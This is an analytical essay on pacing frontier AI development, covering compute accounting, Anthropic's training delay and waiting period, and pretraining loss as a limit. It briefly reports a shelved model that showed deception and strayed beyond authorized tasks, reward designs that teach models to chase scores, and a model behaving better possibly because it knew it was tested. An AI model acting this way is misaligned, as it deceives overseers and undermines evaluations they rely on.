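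In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure whether progress had sped up, which an increase in code doesn't necessarily show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They found that Anthropic's version of an index combining scores on many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

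Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it's unclear how well the estimate carries over to messier work.

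The uncertainty is much larger than the likely effect of the staff transfer. A 5 percent loss of output would reduce a rate of 1.9 to about 1.8, and no one could detect that change with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So if Anthropic's progress still looks fast next spring, that won't show that moving the researchers didn't slow it.

METR tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below 50 percent. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration,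 but companies also use a lot of compute for experiments that never lead to a released model, so compute could still have contributed.

Which safety measures would slow research depends partly on whether AI labor or R&D compute drives the acceleration. If AI labor does, a waiting period before a new model can help with research should have a large effect. If R&D compute does, limiting compute should work better, and Tadepalli says his result favors regulating compute.

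It may also determine whether one of Anthropic's safety thresholds applies. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration," which requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI automating research, rather than more compute, be a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The case for that is weaker under Tadepalli's accounting.

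AI labor may be better at some kinds of research than others. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and much safety research has no clear right answer, so agents might speed it up less. Suppose, as an example, that agents complete 16 percent of a set of capability research tasks but only 10 percent of a similar set of safety research tasks.

With that gap, a company would need 1.6 times as much AI labor to complete the same number of tasks for safety as for capability. If the gap applied equally to all safety research, 6 percent of compute would achieve about as much as 3.75 percent would without it. The real gap could be smaller or zero. But any such gap would weaken the argument that safety will keep up automatically because AI speeds up all research. A developer that relies on agents for safety work has to check how well they do it, which takes human attention that is already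 scarce.

### What counts as capability work

Companies can report very different safety shares for the same work. Suppose a developer uses 80 percent of its R&D compute purely to make models more capable, 15 percent on alignment training that also makes them more capable, and 5 percent on research that improves only safety. It could report a safety share of 20 percent if it sorts projects by purpose, or 5 percent if it counts only work with no benefit to capability.

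Westover and Sheffield have proposed one definition of capability activities. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose another in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, counting compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes compute used for experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models in-house to help with any of these. InstructGPT's training would count as capability work under this rule, even though its purpose was alignment.

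Dean and Larsen chose such a broad definition so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. A developer that had agreed to limit capability research would have a strong incentive to call its projects safety research, so they care most that research outside the limit can't add much capability. The definition suits that purpose but is a poor measure of a company's effort on safety. It doesn't count methods that make models both safer and better, which are the kind rivals are most likely to copy.

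Under the proposed scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code and data. It converts usage on different chips to a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects. These are chosen at random in proportion to their compute, so a big training run hidden among the safety projects would have a good chance of appearing in the sample. An outside auditor checks the result.

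Their example of a company that isn't pacing itself looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64 |
| Serving customers | 19 |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 |
| Non-capability R&D | 4 |
| Idle | 7 |

Non-capability R&D is about 6 percent of all R&D here, close to Anthropic's July figure for safety. Classifiers use as much compute as all non-capability research and about a fifth as much as serving customers. That one-fifth ratio is closer to the ratio for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers than for its current ones, which use much less compute. A company that switched to the current kind could nearly double its non-capability research without taking compute from capability R&D.

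Dean and Larsen then show the same company slowing its own development by cutting the share of compute used for capabilities from 66 to 20 percent. Another 51 percent serves customers and so still earns money. A developer that did this alone would lose much of its speed but might well increase its revenue, at least until competitors with better models took its customers.

By Greenblatt's formula, cutting the share of compute from 66 to 20 percent would slow progress by 42 percent if labor stayed the same. If compute is the only limit, the cut would slow progress by 70 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, because agents also run on these chips and the company would have fewer agents. This slowdown is far greater than any of the estimates for moving staff.

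The slowdown from such a cut would also be temporary. Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If the company's computing power grew that fast and capability work stayed at 20 percent of the total, capability work would have as much compute as before the cut in about ten months. Only a limit on the absolute amount of capability compute, or a share that keeps falling, would hold research at a slower pace.

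The other difficulty is that a company could cheat by using chips outside the reported total or misclassifying capability work, and Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme isn't robust enough against this. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to deceive them. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but much less useful for checking how much goes to safety research, because that entire share may be no larger than the error. They also recommend publishing the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, starting with the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires.

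Counting staff is no easier, and nobody has proposed as detailed a way to do it. There is no log of code and data for a person's time, and one researcher may spend the morning on a training method and the afternoon checking whether it makes models deceptive.

### What society might spend

These figures don't show whether 6 percent is enough. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that the United States as a whole should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI (reported in Gilson 2026).

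The calculation values a human life at $10 million, the figure American agencies generally use when they assess safety rules. Removing a 1 percent chance of one death is therefore worth $100,000, which is more than GDP per person, about $86,000. If AI posed a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, and spending could eliminate that risk, Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's income to do so.

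Using the same values, 1 percent of GDP is $860 per person. Spending that much for a year is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by $860 / $10 million, or about 1 in 12,000. This is how Jones gets such large numbers without believing that disaster is likely. He compares the problem with COVID. By his estimate, the country gave up around 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected.

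Nobody knows how large the risk is, when it might arrive or how well the spending would work. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for these and other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, and in some simulations it was over 20 percent. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or nothing could be done about it. The average in the rest must therefore be about 12 percent.

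The weakest part of Jones's argument is probably its assumption about how well the spending would work. So few people are trained in work like interpretability that the field couldn't quickly turn even $10 billion a year into useful research. The argument supports building up the field, and funding safeguards that can use more money now, better than it supports any particular budget for next year.

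Jones's argument is also about society as a whole, and a single company faces a different calculation. Anthropic would bear the full cost of its safety spending, while other people would get nearly all of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Even if it put all of its compute spending, now close to $40 billion a year, into safety, it would cover only about an eighth of Jones's $310 billion minimum. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which competitors would also pay. But a 10 percent tax on Anthropic's compute spending would raise only about $4 billion, so most of the $310 billion would have to come from taxpayers outside the AI industry.

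## Delays chosen by single companies and how far they moved AI progress

Moving staff and chips to safety work slows research indirectly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also caused delays directly by withholding finished models, and Anthropic postponed training a new one. Forecasters have estimated how some of these delays affect the pace of AI progress, and they found that the best-known delay matters least.

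### What the companies held back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement's organizers cited this decision. Dropping the commitments sped the company up only if they would otherwise have forced a pause, which nobody has shown. But it made the delays Anthropic announced nine months later look more voluntary.

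In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model.

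That wait probably didn't change what the best public model could do. Anthropic scores models on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4. If GPT-6.1 was no better than its successor, releasing it in October wouldn't have put OpenAI in front. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

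Other companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). These launches came too soon after OpenAI's decision for the companies to have trained large models in response, so they would almost certainly have happened anyway.

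OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed any pause in training that autumn. A LessWrong user, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount, but gave no source. By November, OpenAI had an unreleased model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so its research evidently continued.

### Anthropic's November decisions

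On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety hadn't progressed enough by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new advanced models until its misuse classifiers improved.

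The third measure was the 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During this period, the company won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can use it for other work, including safety research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented this as a small first step toward a speed limit.

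Holding back a release, by contrast, leaves a company's own researchers free to use its best model. Four days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores for three models that the company had not released. 机器之心 gives these figures, in which a lower pretraining loss means that a model predicts text better:

| Anthropic model (2026) | Pretraining loss | AECI |
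|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's researchers were already using the November model internally, while the strongest model available to customers was Fable 5.2. The November model scored 6.9 points higher, a bigger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A pause in releases may widen the gap between internal and released models, because it reduces the number of chips a company needs for customers without taking any from research.

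### What six weeks does in a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. The group has a forecasting model that can estimate how far a policy moves those dates.

In the model, researchers, AI systems and chips for experiments together produce better training methods. Those methods get more capability from each unit of training compute, so the next AI's capability depends on both the methods and the amount of compute. That AI then does more of the research, which speeds up progress. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so the forecasters try a wide range of assumptions and report the median result.

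In that model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which implies that the company recovers more than nine-tenths of the lost time. Lifland and his colleagues think the true delay is slightly longer.

The developer can make up part of the delay because its researchers still run smaller experiments, so the large run starts with better methods than it would have used in November. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that such improvements make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, six weeks of research makes it 1.23 times as efficient. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), outsiders usually guess that the largest runs take three to four months. A run that would have taken 15 weeks could then reach the same result in about 12, so the model would arrive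 about three weeks late instead of six.

Most of those three weeks don't carry over to later models either. Suppose the new model would have made the company's research 10 percent faster. Without it for three weeks, the company does in 21 days what it could have done in about 19, so it loses about two days. If dangerous capabilities are still several models away, the delay postpones them by roughly those two days. This example shows how a delay of weeks can shrink to days, though the AI Futures Project calculated its figure differently.

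In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which supports the assumption that progress comes more from better methods than from larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run.

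But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. The delay slows progress less if Anthropic uses the idle pretraining chips for other capability research. Researchers who want to run more experiments than their chips allow might even find better methods during the delay than they would have without it. Anthropic has moved some capability staff to safety work, which should offset part of this gain, but outsiders can't tell how much unless Anthropic reports how it used the chips.

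Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning. In early 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before.

gw argues that much of this was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that's right, ideas piled up while the large runs were going badly, and OpenAI used them all when the runs worked again. AI assistance and additional chips could also explain some of the sudden improvement. But the episode fits the forecasters' view that a late run loses much less than the time it is late.

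### Why Amodei calls six weeks very substantial

Amodei judges the delay against the short gaps between the leading American companies, which he says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads by three months, losing a full six weeks would halve its lead.

If it loses only three days of progress, though, it gives up about a thirtieth of that lead. Both descriptions can be accurate for a while. During the weeks without the new model, Anthropic may lose customers, revenue and some of its ability to attract researchers. Those losses matter to a company that has just sold shares to the public, but most of them don't slow research.

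The estimate of two to three days seems closer to the truth for research, as long as experiments continue. It could be too low if researchers can learn some things only from full-scale runs. A method that works in a small experiment can fail in a large run, and a company that starts the run six weeks late discovers the failure up to six weeks late. That part of the delay would carry over to later models.

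Anthropic's delay sets the whole field back by between a few days and six weeks if its lead is longer than the delay and rivals don't change their plans. If Anthropic isn't ahead, the field loses no time. Kaplan's figures don't show who is ahead, because Anthropic doesn't know how OpenAI's unreleased November model scores on the capability index.

### Why two weeks can cost more than six

In the AI Futures Project's model, the 14-day waiting period has a much larger effect than the six-week delay, provided the company keeps it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

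| Waiting period | Delay in fully automating AI research | Delay in automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. For the longer period, the forecasters also made the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that upgraded its internal models in many small steps might argue that most of those steps didn't count.

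A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop, because it keeps the newest AI out of the research that produces the next one. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one did, a company that waits *L* days loses *L*(1 − 1/*r*) days of work at the new speed. A 14-day wait therefore loses 1.3 days if the model makes research 10 percent faster, and 7 days if it doubles the speed. This loss recurs with every new model, whereas Anthropic has postponed only one pretraining run.

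This also explains why the later milestone moves further. A waiting period has little effect while people still do most of the important work, but once AI can do nearly all the research, a company depends heavily on its newest model, and being without it slows the company more.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise inadequate almost beyond words. In an earlier post, he had compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the new essay, he thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. To show how little the promise might achieve, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability.

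Six 14-day waits would cause a company to lose 84 days of research only if its research stopped completely during each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 42 days of work at the new models' speed. The promise would therefore delay a company by weeks, and its value depends on how much safety work the company can do in that time. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and likes the idea of practicing the technique, but he recommends much longer waits.

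A waiting period gives rivals without one a recurring advantage, which is largest when AI is contributing most to research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait "as an experiment" and could stop at any time. Its commercial reason to stop would be strongest when its rivals' advantage is largest.

### Measuring pace by pretraining loss

To tell whether a company has slowed down, outsiders need a measure of its speed. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, together with other measurements. After pretraining, researchers show a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 40 percent has a loss of 0.92, and raising that probability to 50 percent lowers the loss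 to 0.69.

OpenAI's figures, from a sample of its own code, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased November model. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

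The timing may matter more than the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. For a limit above that range to restrain anyone, companies would have to negotiate it quickly.

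Loss does have advantages over ordinary tests. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, and researchers can measure it before reinforcement learning, when the model may be less dangerous. It also remains useful as models improve, whereas benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

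Kaplan welcomes loss as a research tool and an early warning, but objects to using it as a limit. His most persuasive evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, whose figures 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and 2025 also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

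A developer could also deliberately make its pretraining loss look worse, such as by changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results. Davidmanheim agrees that someone could sabotage a loss figure, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

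Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that the smaller models would be riskier, he cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which scores for misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

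That evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to check. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

Rules that cover only one stage of training have already gone out of date once. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies turned to other methods. By late 2026, Raschka read OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A law written in 2025 that ignored pretraining would have missed much of OpenAI's improvement the following year.

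Comparing two companies' losses also requires an adjustment, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models have the same total loss of 1.5 on a word, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.5. Measuring loss per word or per character fixes this, but the companies would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI used only a small sample of its code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change in its trend may be a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

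Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to all limits on models because researchers keep finding better methods while a limit holds, so a company could advance very quickly once it ended. He would rather restrict the compute used for AI research, with waiting periods as his second choice. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also want to restrict that compute. By that standard, a company that postpones a training run without limiting its other research has barely restricted itself.

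Kaplan proposes combining loss, scores after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would also test unreleased models. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these measures at once, but people would have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

### A gap in the schedule or good publicity

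Some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up nothing. On StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a new generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Kaplan's figures make this more plausible because they show that Anthropic had a new, much stronger model in November. A company with limited chips might well improve that model before starting another.

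Amodei says the original plan was to start in November. Another commenter argued that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, which is reasonable because thousands of people work at Anthropic and several have recently criticized it in public. But employees might honestly disagree about whether the planned date was realistic. Large projects often slip, and a company can call some of the slippage caution without anyone lying. METR's evaluators could look for scheduling documents from before the decision.

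Others see a commercial strategy. After Amodei's first essay, Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but protects Anthropic from competition. On this view, Anthropic's warnings about danger are marketing, and rules it already knows how to follow would burden its competitors more. Trent wrote this in September, before Anthropic had delayed anything.

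Anthropic's investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay. The company had gone public on November 19, and ABC News reported that its shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price. Investors may also have expected a safer company to face fewer lawsuits and sell more to cautious customers, or they may have agreed with the AI Futures Project that a six-week delay does little harm.

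A delay that benefits the company commercially is still a real delay, though, and the benefit could encourage rivals to copy it. A commercial motive would be more worrying for measures such as a waiting period, whose benefits depend on the company keeping them up after they stop being popular.

### The missing comparison

We can't observe what would have happened in these cases if the company hadn't waited. If Anthropic's next model turns out to be excellent, nobody will know whether it would have been just as good six weeks earlier. Outsiders can compare it with the trend in earlier models, but that trend is too noisy to reveal a short delay.

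Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points on AECI between August and November, or 3.5 points a month. Losing the full six weeks would put the company about 5 points below that trend, and losing three days would put it about a third of a point below. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro on the original index. That range is almost 7 points wide, so even the larger loss might not be visible in a single score.

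Pretraining loss has less random error but a similar problem. Anthropic's unreleased models improved by about 0.0043 a month, so a six-week delay would leave the next model about 0.006 behind. That equals the difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and a change in model size could easily produce a gap that small.

A rival is a useful comparison only if the two companies would otherwise have progressed at similar rates, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic slows down next spring, the cause may be the delay or shrinking gains from its last method. OpenAI also held back a model that autumn, so it isn't an example of a company that didn't delay.

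The waiting period is easier to learn from because it should happen repeatedly. Anthropic could record how many experiments its capability teams finish, and how much those experiments improve training, in the two weeks before and after each new model becomes available to them. It could also vary the length of the wait between models. Embedded evaluators could check the records, and within a year Anthropic might have data where there are now only forecasts. The pretraining delay will be harder to evaluate, even if Anthropic publishes its original schedule, the scores it expected from the model and how it used the idle chips.
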